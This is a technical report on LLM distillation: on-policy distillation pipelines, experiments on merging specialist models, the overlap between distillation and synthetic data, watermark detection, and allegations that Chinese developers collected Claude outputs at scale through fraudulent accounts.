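Training one model to be good at everything by reinforcement learning is difficult. Training skills one after another erodes the earlier ones, and training them all together can make them interfere with one another. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), most frontier laboratories address this by training a separate expert for each domain and then distilling all the experts into one student.

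*DeepSeek-V4* describes this pipeline. DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, had a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, and V4 replaces that stage entirely with on-policy distillation. DeepSeek first trains a specialist for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent work or following instructions. Each specialist starts from the same base model and goes through supervised fine-tuning on examples from its domain, followed by GRPO. DeepSeek also trains specialists for three levels of reasoning effort, using different length penalties. For tasks that no test can check, the model being trained also judges its own answers against written criteria.

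More than ten of these specialists then teach a single student, which minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is one of the $N$ specialists and $w_i$ is its weight. The student learns from the mathematics specialist on mathematics problems and from the coding specialist on programming tasks.

Developers disagree about how much of the teacher's probability distribution to use. *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialists using only the teacher's probability for the token that the student wrote, with no reward for right answers. This method takes less compute, but DeepSeek found that it gives noisy updates and often makes training unstable, so DeepSeek compares the teacher's and student's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Storing these probabilities for every position would take too much space because the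 vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so DeepSeek stores the teacher's last internal state at each position, which is much smaller, and recomputes the teacher's probabilities when it needs them.

Four other developers use versions of the same idea. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Xiaomi's version, used for MiMo-V2-Flash, and *GLM-5* (2026) describes the version used by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Hugging Face provides details of the version used for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and study notes by Diogenes / Oratis cover the one used for Kimi K3.

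| Model | Developer | Teachers | Purpose of the distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | More than ten specialists | Merge skills, in place of mixed reinforcement learning |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi | Specialists in mathematics, code, instructions, software engineering and tool use | Merge skills |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | Final models from earlier training stages | Restore skills lost along the way |
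| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | More than ten specialists | Merge skills |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Nine specialists, by domain and reasoning effort | Merge skills |

GLM-5 is an exception because Zhipu trains a single model in stages, first on reasoning and then on general tasks, and at the end uses the models from those stages as teachers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a similar use of distillation to recover test scores that had fallen during specialised stages of reinforcement learning. Smaller projects have also adopted the method. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* describes merging five models, each specialised in a different kind of coding.

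Hugging Face notes that the teachers in these pipelines are usually no larger than the student. They come from the same base model and are better than the student only in their own domain. In the distillation of R1 into small Qwen and Llama models, by contrast, the teacher was much larger and came from another model family.

### Tests of merging

Ma and colleagues compared several ways of merging skills in an Alibaba model with 30 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model on a broad set of examples, then used reinforcement learning to train three specialists from it. The last column below shows what share of the gap between the fine-tuned model and the specialists each method closed, averaged over the three domains.

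| Method | AIME 2025 | IFBench | SWE-bench Verified | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.4 | 42.7 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Specialist in each domain | 54.8 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 100% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 47.8 | 53.7 | 39.6 | 33% |
| Reinforcement learning, one domain at a time | 48.5 | 77.1 | 47.8 | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' text | 51.6 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 82% |
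| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 49.4 | 78.2 | 48.8 | 86% |
| Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 52.7 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 88% |
| On-policy distillation | 51.5 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 94% |

IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether it can repair software. On-policy distillation closed 91% to 95% of the gap in every domain, while most of the other methods did well in one domain and badly in another. For example, a model that learned one domain at a time closed 98% of the gap in following instructions, which it learned first, but only 57% in mathematics, which it learned second.

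On-policy distillation has a modest lead over mixed reinforcement learning on SWE-bench Verified, eight of 500 tasks, but scored lower on AIME 2025. It needed only about 25,000 to 30,000 attempts in each of two domains to level off near its teachers' scores, while mixed reinforcement learning needed 150,000 or more. But the specialists had already used about that many attempts each, so the whole pipeline doesn't take fewer attempts. Its main practical advantage may be organisational, because different teams can train the specialists at the same time and a failed run affects only one of them.

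The method also works on larger models. On the 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash, the merged model equalled or beat its teachers on five of seven tests and fell short by 2.2 points on IFBench and 0.8 on SWE-bench Verified. Developers can repeat the process. Ma and colleagues trained new mathematics and instruction specialists from the merged 30-billion-parameter model, then distilled them back into that model. It closed 99% of the original gap, up from 94% before the second round.

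### Why the teacher has to resemble the student

A stronger teacher from elsewhere can make the results worse. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics. The student's score on AIME 2025 ended almost unchanged at 45.6%, and its score on AIME 2026 fell from 54.5% to 51.6%. In a second version, which used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, training collapsed and the student scored 0.9% on AIME 2025.

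The outside teacher's probabilities were too far from the student's. At the start of training, the divergence per token was about 0.19 with the outside teacher and 0.04 with the specialist. A distant teacher gives low probabilities to much of what the student writes, so the student gets mostly penalties. A penalty for "piano" makes the student less likely to write that word but doesn't show it that "fever" would be better.

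Similarly, *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Uni* (2026) reports that one of NVIDIA's own Nemotron models was a better teacher than Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, although Kimi is the stronger model. NVIDIA attributes this to Kimi's different way of splitting text into tokens and different format for reasoning traces. The comparison was an early, exploratory one on an unfinished model, so it is weaker evidence than the test by Ma and colleagues.

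The teacher and student don't have to start from the same model. The Qwen team successfully used larger Qwen3 models to teach smaller ones, but those students had already trained on a teacher's text, which brings the two models' probabilities closer together. When Thinking Machines Lab tried the 8-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models as teachers for its 8-billion-parameter base model, the smaller teacher worked slightly better. The important condition seems to be that the student often writes text the teacher could have written, and starting both from the same model is the most reliable way to achieve this.

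### A model as its own teacher

The closest possible teacher is the same model with more information. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, uses this form of self-distillation for its model Composer 2.5. According to Hugging Face, Cursor adds a hint to the prompt that describes the behaviour it wants. The model with the hint then serves as the teacher for the same model without the hint, and a per-token KL loss pulls the two together. After training, the model behaves as if it had seen the hint. (Microsoft uses "self-distillation" for something else, the fine-tuning of a fresh copy on traces from an earlier run.)

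The extra information can also be a worked solution, a demonstration or feedback on a failed attempt. Song and Zheng call it privileged information, because the student won't have it in normal use. The method uses information the developer already has to create the teacher, so it needs no stronger model.

An earlier version of a model can also be its teacher. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and ordinary chat. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. The company then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on general chat prompts. The instruction score recovered to 83%, and the document score rose to 41%.

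LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), which announces a free training tool, reports that self-distillation shortened a model's reasoning without lowering its performance. The experiment used no task reward and ran on one server with eight chips.

### Skills transfer better than facts

Students that train on a teacher's text pick up reasoning habits more readily than facts. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, found a much sharper divide in on-policy distillation. To create facts that no model could already know or work out, they made 25 random tables, each listing an output digit for every pair of input digits. The student learned 20 of the tables and practised using them in a chain, where each step takes the previous result. It did not see the other five tables or any "trees", which are problems that require working out separate branches,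 remembering the results and combining them.

Tang and Yang then trained one teacher on the five missing tables and another on trees, and distilled each into a copy of the student. The control teacher was an unimproved copy of the student. They averaged the results over four models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters. Students of the tree teacher solved 79.1% of trees whose shapes had not appeared in any training, compared with 0.7% for students of the control teacher. Students of the table teacher answered only 13.1% of single lookups in the five tables and 0.5% of chains that used them. One student laid out every step of a chain correctly but filled in wrong numbers, such as 0135 where the table gave 8135.

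The main cause is the reverse KL divergence. Suppose the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.001. The student will write that answer about once in a thousand attempts, so training can almost never reward it. Comparing the models' full distributions helps little. If both models divide the remaining probability in the same proportions, the gradient pushing up the right answer's logit is about 0.99 with forward KL but only about 0.01 with reverse KL.

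When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, accuracy on the new tables rose from 11% to 54% for a Qwen model and from 33% to 94% for a Gemma model. Whether the student or the teacher had written the text made almost no difference. Fine-tuning on a teacher's text also minimises forward KL, though with more noise, so a customer who receives only text may lose little when teaching a model facts.

Tang and Yang also tested real questions. One teacher answered 84.6% of 809 questions about facts from 2026, but its student's score fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. A mathematics teacher scored 43.8% on 201 competition problems, and its student improved from 17.4% to 23.9%. That improvement is only 13 problems, or a quarter of the gap to the teacher. Outside the artificial task, the evidence that facts don't transfer is therefore stronger than the evidence that skills do.

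Researchers disagree about whether distillation gives a model new skills, as they do about reinforcement learning. Tang and Yang cite the Qwen team's finding that on-policy distillation raised pass@64 in mathematics while reinforcement learning left it unchanged. But they also cite studies in which the original models caught up with their distilled versions when given enough attempts.

### Performance beyond the training tasks

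A merged model can match its teachers on the tasks it trained on and still get worse at others. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*. The distilled models reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on tests close to the training data, but on harder mathematics tests they scored 2% to 16% below the model they had started from.

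Some of the loss came from the teachers. Specialists trained on a single set of mathematics problems lost 11.4 points on average on the harder tests, and their students lost 8.6. But the students still lost 3.0 points when the teacher was Qwen3-32B, which is better than the starting model on most of the tests. One student learned programming from one teacher and how to handle long documents from another. It improved at both skills separately, but did about as well as before on programming tasks that involved long documents.

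These experiments probably make the problem look worse than it is in a commercial pipeline. One training set, GSM8K, contains school-level word problems, and an extensively trained model could easily lose some of its ability by practising only on those. Wang and colleagues also counted a mathematics test as close to the training data only if all three specialists kept more than 97% of the original score on it, so each test in the other group was one on which at least one specialist had got worse. The losses disappeared when the researchers used both a stronger teacher and broader data. Merging by distillation also lost fewer points on the harder tests than mixed reinforcement learning did (11.2 compared with 15.7).

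Another possible improvement is to let several teachers guide the same answer. In the usual method, one specialist teacher scores the whole attempt, even if the problem needs several skills. *MOPD-Router* (2026) reports that choosing and weighting the teachers separately for each token raised the average score across nine tests by about 4 points over the usual method.

### What an outsider can do

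On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote, which a customer of a closed model usually can't get. An API that returns probabilities only for the teacher's own answers isn't enough, because the teacher has to score the student's text. The two models' probabilities might also be too far apart for the method to work well. Developers therefore mostly use this form of distillation, the strongest one, with their own models.

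*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) confirms that text-only access rules out the standard white-box methods, but describes substitutes that let a student learn from its own attempts. Some use the closed model to judge the student's attempts, which takes a great many requests. Others train a separate judge on answers collected from the closed model. This takes fewer requests, but the judge gives one score per answer instead of one per token, and those scores can be unreliable. The substitutes can still do better than simple fine-tuning on the closed model's text, so outsiders can use on-policy distillation without the model's probabilities, though in a weaker form.

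Text from another company's model can also enter the pipeline earlier, during the supervised fine-tuning that specialists start with, because the examples can come from any model. Ma and colleagues built all their specialists from one Qwen model but used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to write their instruction-following examples. If Kimi K3 learned from Claude, as Moonshot's accusers allege, it most likely did so at this stage, and the merging step would then have passed what the specialists learned on to the final model.

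## Where does distillation end and synthetic data begin?

The two terms overlap because synthetic data is a kind of training data, while distillation is a relationship between two models. If Claude writes a solution and a student model trains on it, the solution is synthetic data and the training is distillation. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), covers distillation in its chapter on synthetic data. Cases are harder to classify when a stronger model helps make the training data but doesn't write the answers.

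### Six jobs for a stronger model

Suppose a developer wants to train a small model on 10,000 programming exercises. One of them asks for a function that merges overlapping meetings in a calendar. The developer can pay for access to another company's stronger model.

The most direct use of a stronger model is to have it write full solutions, which the student learns to predict token by token. The student can pick up the method (sort the meetings by start time, then compare each with the one before), the code's layout, the comments and any mistakes. This is distillation in the broad sense that Anthropic and the US agencies use, but not in addxorrol's narrow sense.

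In other cases, a person writes the solution and the stronger model only rewrites it, with clearer names and an explanation of each step. The model then supplies the explanation but not the method. Rewriting can still make a text easier to learn from. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) points out that a human solution may begin with the final answer, which a model cannot predict at that point, whereas a model's version puts the steps in an order that a model can follow. Moonshot had a model rewrite encyclopedic text for Kimi K2. According to *Kimi K2*, an early version scored 23.8% on short factual questions after ten passes through the original text and 28.9% after one pass through ten different rewrites, although the facts were already in the original. For some people, whether this is distillation depends on who owns the rewriting model. Interconnects calls synthetic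 data from a model one doesn't own "all arguably distillation", but considers most processing of this kind benign.

The stronger model could instead write exercises for the student to solve by reinforcement learning. Training then changes only the probabilities of tokens that the student wrote, so the student never learns to imitate the stronger model's text, but the stronger model still chooses what the student practises. Anthropic counts this as distillation too, since its account of the campaigns against Claude includes requests for "tens of thousands of unique tasks" for reinforcement learning.

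A fourth possibility is filtering, in which the student writes several answers and the stronger model picks the best. Choosing one answer out of eight conveys at most three bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A 300-token solution written by the stronger model might convey 150 bits, if the student finds each token mildly surprising (half a bit). Microsoft evidently doesn't count filtering as distillation, since it used an Alibaba model to score web pages for MAI-Thinking-1. Olmo 3's developers used Google's Gemma models to check scientific PDFs for personal information and dropped 4.9% of the collection as a result, but it would be odd to call Olmo 3 a student of Gemma for that reason.

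Grading is harder to classify. If the stronger model marks each of the student's attempts against 13 equally weighted pass-or-fail criteria, there are 14 possible scores, so each score carries less than four bits. With eight attempts at each of the 10,000 exercises, the grades convey up to about 300,000 bits, compared with 1.5 million for the written solutions. After five passes through the exercises, the grades could have conveyed as much information as the solutions, and that information would be about the student's own mistakes.

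Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader of this kind, and calls this distillation. According to Interconnects, DeepSeek was probably experimenting with grading criteria, and was extremely unlikely to have been using Claude in a live reinforcement-learning run, because the requests came through so many separate accounts. DeepSeek could also have used the grades to select examples for fine-tuning or to train its own grader.

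Finally, the stronger model could write the tests and set up the software that runs them. The tests then score attempts without further help from the model, but they still reflect its judgement. If they omit the case where one meeting ends at noon and another starts then, the student may never learn to handle it. Anthropic's broad usage nearly covers this too. The developer would more naturally call it programming, since people buy these models partly to write tests.

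### Agents that make the whole dataset

One pipeline often combines several of these jobs. To teach Kimi K2 to use software tools, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and generated over 20,000 imaginary ones, in fields such as financial trading and robot control. It gave thousands of AI agents different sets of tools, along with tasks and written criteria for success. Language models simulated the users and the tools, including occasional tool failures. A judge model kept only the attempts that met the criteria. Moonshot used real sandboxes where realism mattered most, as in coding.

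*Kimi K2* reports that K1.5, an earlier Moonshot model, and other in-house models generated candidate responses for fine-tuning. By that account, Moonshot was learning from its own models. If it had used Claude to simulate the user or judge the responses, the pipeline would have looked the same from outside, but Anthropic would have called it distillation.

*Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Meta in which an agent manages the process. The agent, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, reads a computer science paper and writes a question, a reference answer and a list of grading criteria. Two Qwen models, with 397 billion and 4 billion parameters, then try to answer the question. The agent keeps the question only if the large model scores at least 65%, the small one scores under 50%, and the gap is at least 20 points. Otherwise it tries again from a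 different angle. An accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average, and in 80% of the failed rounds the question was too easy.

The researchers obtained 1,300 good questions from more than 10,000 papers. They trained the small Qwen model on these questions by reinforcement learning, with Kimi K2.6 as the grader. They then compared it with a copy trained on 1,300 questions that Kimi had written in a single attempt. The table gives average scores in percent.

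| Training of the small model | Test on single-attempt questions | Test on the agent's questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 36.6 |
| Single-attempt questions | 72.7 | 50.0 |
| The agent's questions | 77.4 | 63.2 |

The agent's questions worked better on both tests. With legal documents, the single-attempt questions were too hard rather than too easy. The small model averaged 15.9% on them and often scored zero, which left GRPO little to learn from, so the agent had to make them easier.

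Kimi K2.6 wrote the questions and the grading criteria, and graded the answers in both training and the final tests. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the small model learning what Kimi K2.6 rewards. That would be a transfer from one model to another, even though the small model wrote every answer it trained on.

### Four ways to draw the line

Microsoft's phi models show how unclear the line between distillation and synthetic data can be. Abdin and colleagues write that earlier phi models "largely distill" GPT-4 but that phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, goes beyond distillation because it surpasses its teacher in some subjects. It scored 56.1% on GPQA and 80.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 50.6% and 74.6% for GPT-4o. It also did well on a mathematics competition held after its training data was collected, so leaked test questions are an unlikely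 explanation. But on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, it scored 3.0%, compared with 39.4% for GPT-4o.

Phi-4 could overtake its teacher, GPT-4o, because it learned from human text, majority votes and code tests as well as from GPT-4o's ordinary answers. Its training data included about 400 billion tokens of synthetic text in 50 broad types, most of which started from human-written pages, questions or code. Microsoft had a model answer each collected question several times. It discarded questions on which all the answers agreed (too easy) or none did (too hard or unclear), and used the majority answer for the rest. It also ran the generated code to check it. Phi-4's scores show that these additions mattered, but GPT-4o may still have contributed a lot.

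One could instead draw the line by technique, as *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) does. The student first warms up on text that a large model generated, which the paper calls synthetic data. It then learns to match a teacher's probabilities on human-annotated examples, a step the paper calls knowledge distillation. This distinction does not fit the small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. DeepSeek calls them distilled, although they learned from text without token probabilities.

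They are also a problem for a distinction based on ownership, such as the one Interconnects suggests, because DeepSeek owned the teacher model. Anthropic also describes laboratories distilling their own models. Ownership affects whether a developer needs permission to use a model as a teacher, but not whether the model can be one.

A third test is whether the stronger model's text enters the student's training set. Meta's experiment doesn't meet this test, since Kimi K2.6 shaped nearly everything about the training except the answers. Neither does SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that the French company Pleias and its academic partners describe in *It's All Training* (2026). They had an unnamed frontier model write examples, then fine-tuned two helper models on them. One helper writes questions about passages from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, and the other writes reasoned answers.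 The helpers then wrote most of the corpus. *It's All Training* says that training on DeepSeek-R1's traces "amounts to distillation", but its own students learned from a frontier model indirectly, through the helpers.

That influence may have been substantial. A 600-million-parameter student trained on SYNTH, with no separate fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, came within 0.7 points of Alibaba's similar-sized Qwen3-0.6B on open-ended tests and within 4.7 on multiple-choice tests, after far less training. Identical models trained on ordinary Wikipedia text or educational PDFs scored 16 to 17 points lower on multiple choice, even after fine-tuning. Removing the reasoning traces from SYNTH made almost no difference on multiple choice and lowered open-ended scores by 2.3 points, so most of the benefit seems to come from turning encyclopedia articles into varied questions and answers.

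The last test, and the one providers' terms usually use, is intent to compete. Interconnects reports that academics and small American developers worried about these terms in 2022 and 2023, but that no provider took action against them. Intent is hard to establish from outside. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. More importantly, a developer can openly train a competing model on another company's outputs without breaking any rule, as happened with Inkling.

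### Inkling and Kimi K2.5

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released Inkling in July 2026. According to its announcement, the company pretrained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. It then ran an initial round of supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data from open-weight models "including Kimi K2.5", a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. This round used a small fraction of the computing power in post-training, most of which went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million rollouts. Some commentary describes Inkling as a Western model built with Chinese help, which is true of the initial fine-tuning stage.

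The company trained Inkling itself, using examples written by Kimi K2.5 and other models for a cold start. Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 51.3% for Kimi K2.5, but the two were about level on GPQA Diamond (87.2% and 87.9%). On a test of harmful requests, Inkling scored 78.0% for safe behaviour and Kimi K2.5 scored 54.1%. Nobody has published a version of Inkling without the cold start, so we can't tell from these scores how much Kimi K2.5 contributed.

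*To Distill, or Not to Distill?*, an essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, uses this case to argue that American developers face a paradox. They can legally learn from a Chinese open-weight model, but the providers of GPT and Claude forbid the equivalent use of their outputs. The essay describes a chain in which Chinese developers allegedly extract abilities from American models, then pass them to Western companies by releasing open weights. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs, Inkling may have learned from Claude indirectly, but Anthropic's post doesn't say which Kimi model benefited.

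A model trained on another model's outputs can in turn generate synthetic data for other models. Thinking Machines Lab suggests this use for Inkling-Small, a smaller model with the same kind of post-training. Anything a popular open model learned from its teachers can also spread widely through its derivatives. Sequoia quotes a report that derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% of new open-model adaptations in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

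### Learning from a model without asking it anything

Developers also train their models on the outputs of models they have never queried. *Olmo 3* gives an unusually full account because the model's developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, publishes its data. Of the 100 billion tokens in the model's midtraining mixture, about 58 billion come from sources the paper labels synthetic. These include mathematics problems, rewritten code, and questions made from Reddit and Wikipedia. About 7 billion are reasoning traces from datasets that others had already published, including 1.9 billion tokens from Alibaba's QwQ and 246 million from Google's Gemini. Google later hid Gemini's reasoning from users, which Lambert thinks was probably for fear of distillation, but the traces people had already collected remained available.

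Besides using other people's collections, the Olmo 3 project generated its own synthetic data using donated cloud credits and millions of GPU-hours on a government supercomputer, according to Interconnects. A developer with enough computing power can run open-weight teachers itself, so it has less need for an API.

Conversation logs are another route. The imitation models of 2023 were trained on them directly, while Olmo 3's developers used them to help select other training data. They trained a classifier to score the quality of web pages, and the examples of good text they gave it included a million conversations between ordinary users and ChatGPT, as well as two collections written largely by OpenAI's models. The scores helped determine how often each page in a pool of 8 trillion tokens appeared in training. ChatGPT thus influenced which human writing Olmo 3 learned from. The classifier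 may also favour pages written by chatbots, since they resemble its examples.

Text written by models is now common on the web, including in the pages DeepSeek used for pretraining. No filter catches all of it, so a developer that wanted to avoid training on any other model's output would have to exclude most of the recent web.

### Why provenance fades

The Inkling documents show how quickly a teacher model's name can be lost. The announcement names Kimi K2.5. The company's disclosure for the European Union, *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), has only "Internal models and third party models" in the field for the names of any models on the market that generated synthetic data. Its entry under "model dependencies" is "N/A", which is reasonable if the field covers only models built from another model's weights. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions only data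 that was "synthetically generated or augmented". A developer that trains on Inkling's outputs and relies on the disclosure and model card would not learn that Kimi was involved.

Ordinary data cleaning removes other clues to the teacher's identity. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes using DeepSeek-V3.2 to write command-line tasks and complete attempts at them. The researchers then removed "identity leaks", where the teacher gives its name or maker, and discarded responses with Chinese characters. Both steps help prevent the new model from giving the wrong name or switching language without warning, but they also erase the most obvious signs of the teacher.

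Later training changes what remains of the teacher's style. Thinking Machines Lab reports that Inkling's reasoning became terser and lost much of its grammar during reinforcement learning, although the model wasn't specifically rewarded for either change. Any resemblance to Kimi's reasoning style presumably weakened in the process. When a helper model rewrites the data, as with SYNTH, the original teacher's wording may disappear before the student's training begins.

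### What detection can show

Some of the evidence can survive if the teacher's text carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that a secret key creates in the teacher's random choices between likely words. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) found in *Watermark Basins* that students pick up traces of this pattern. Their method needs only a suspect model's answers. For each answer, they compute how the weights of a small reference model would have to change to make that answer more likely. They do the same for text the teacher wrote with the real key and for text it wrote with decoy keys never used in public. After removing the changes common to models in general, they check which key's text the suspect's answers most resemble. With 999 decoys, the real key would come first by luck in about one in a thousand tests of a model that hadn't learned from the teacher's text.

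At that error rate, the method detected 79% of 1,200 students trained on one teacher's mathematical reasoning when the watermark was the easiest kind to detect, and 45% when it was the hardest. The best earlier method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. The signal survived compression and further reinforcement learning. Further training on clean text made it harder to detect from answers alone, though it remained easy to find in the student's weights. The students had at most 8.2 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on a model the size of Kimi.

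A positive result is strong evidence that the teacher's watermarked text was in the student's training data, but it doesn't show whether the developer got the text through fake accounts, a public dataset or web scraping. A negative result is much weaker evidence that the student wasn't trained on the teacher's outputs. The test would miss text from before the watermark existed, including the Claude outputs in Anthropic's February 2026 allegations, because Anthropic began watermarking with models released that August. It would probably also miss a teacher that only graded attempts or invented problems, because the student would not have learned to imitate any watermarked text. In a chain such as Claude to Kimi to Inkling, the signal would have to remain detectable after two rounds of training, diluted by Moonshot's own data in the first and Thinking Machines Lab's in the second.

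### Learning from paid experts

Some AI researchers object that American developers do much the same thing by distilling from human experts. Firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor pay mathematicians, doctors and lawyers to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and developers train on the results. On this view, Chinese laboratories distill from American models instead mainly because a model's answers are much cheaper. China has plenty of experts, so its developers could switch to them if they lost access to American models.

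The comparison with human experts is accurate as a description of training, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same formula whoever wrote the answer. The usual reply is that the experts agreed and were paid, while Anthropic and OpenAI forbid the use of their outputs to train competitors. A laboratory that copies those outputs also avoids much of what its rival spent on experts, computing power and failed experiments. The reply is weaker for pretraining, since most of the people whose web pages went into American models never agreed to this. Sequoia similarly says that all the leading laboratories benefited from openly available data. The comparison therefore gives little support to the idea that learning from someone else's answers is wrong in itself, but it does not answer the objection about permission. It also suggests that losing access to American models would raise Chinese developers'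 costs more than it would limit what they could eventually learn, at least in fields where human experts can still write better solutions than the models.

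## How much have Chinese developers gained from American models?

Anthropic has linked more than 45 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese developers. That is probably enough text to have improved their models noticeably, but nobody has published a measurement of the gain for any of them. The indirect evidence suggests that American outputs save these developers time and computing power, mostly when they start training a model in a new skill, and that the developers do most of the remaining work themselves.

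### The allegations and the replies

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three companies of collecting Claude's outputs through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers.

DeepSeek asked Claude to reason, to grade work against written criteria, and to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy Chinese censors. Some of its prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it, which produces something like a reasoning trace. Moonshot's requests covered coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer, and it later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. MiniMax concentrated on coding agents and tool use.

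Anthropic's evidence about who sent the requests is fairly detailed, though outsiders can't check it. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. None of this shows how the companies used the answers. OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month, and Lawfare reports that Google's complaint concerned 100,000 queries to Gemini.

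Anthropic made the largest allegation in a letter dated 10 June. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 a day. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

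Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model, to develop K3. He also said that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between routes to American models to avoid detection (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). According to Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026), Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. The administration also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. If so, the chips may also have contributed to K3's strength.

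The Chinese embassy in Washington called the K3 claims "entirely unfounded". China's Commerce Ministry went further in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a statement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models at all, while arguing that distillation is common in both countries. The ministry's denial is wrong, since the researchers behind Xiaomi's merging method openly used an OpenAI open-weight model to write training examples, as the model's licence allows.

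In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies, adding StepFun and Z.AI (the international name of Zhipu AI) to the four that Anthropic had accused. The agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategies, that it significantly shortens development and lowers costs, and that the Chinese government was likely aware of the distillation. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's development in AI, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

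### From exchanges to tokens

The number of exchanges is hard to interpret without an estimate of how much text each one contained. Interconnects suggests 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for Moonshot and MiniMax. The table applies that range to all four companies and compares the totals with the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to distill R1 into small Qwen and Llama models.

| Developer | Exchanges | Tokens at 10,000 each | Tokens at 25,000 each | Multiple of the R1 training set |
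|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 3.75 billion | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 85 billion | 8 to 20 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | 325 billion | 30 to 76 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 billion | 720 billion | 67 to 167 |

These totals may be much too high. A coding agent sends the conversation so far with every request, so the same text can be counted many times. The three agencies describe "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which, taken literally, suggests closer to 1,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, Moonshot would have collected 3.4 billion tokens, MiniMax 13 billion and Alibaba 29 billion. Even then, Moonshot would have had nearly as much text as DeepSeek's student models trained on, and the other two several times as much. All three companies probably had enough text to teach a model a good deal.

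Some of the exchanges were probably never meant for training. The agencies say MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write and analyse its own software. That speeds up MiniMax's work, as it would any customer's, but doesn't directly transfer anything to its model. Lambert estimates that a typical supervised fine-tuning dataset has around a million prompts. MiniMax had 13 million exchanges, so it must have discarded most of them or used many for something else.

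Interconnects describes DeepSeek's 150,000 samples as barely a substantive experiment and expects them to have had a negligible effect on the company's next model, V4, but the number of exchanges alone can't establish that. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, the samples would amount to between a third and nine tenths of the R1 training set. Hu and colleagues also got a large improvement in competition mathematics from only 920 of R1's solutions.

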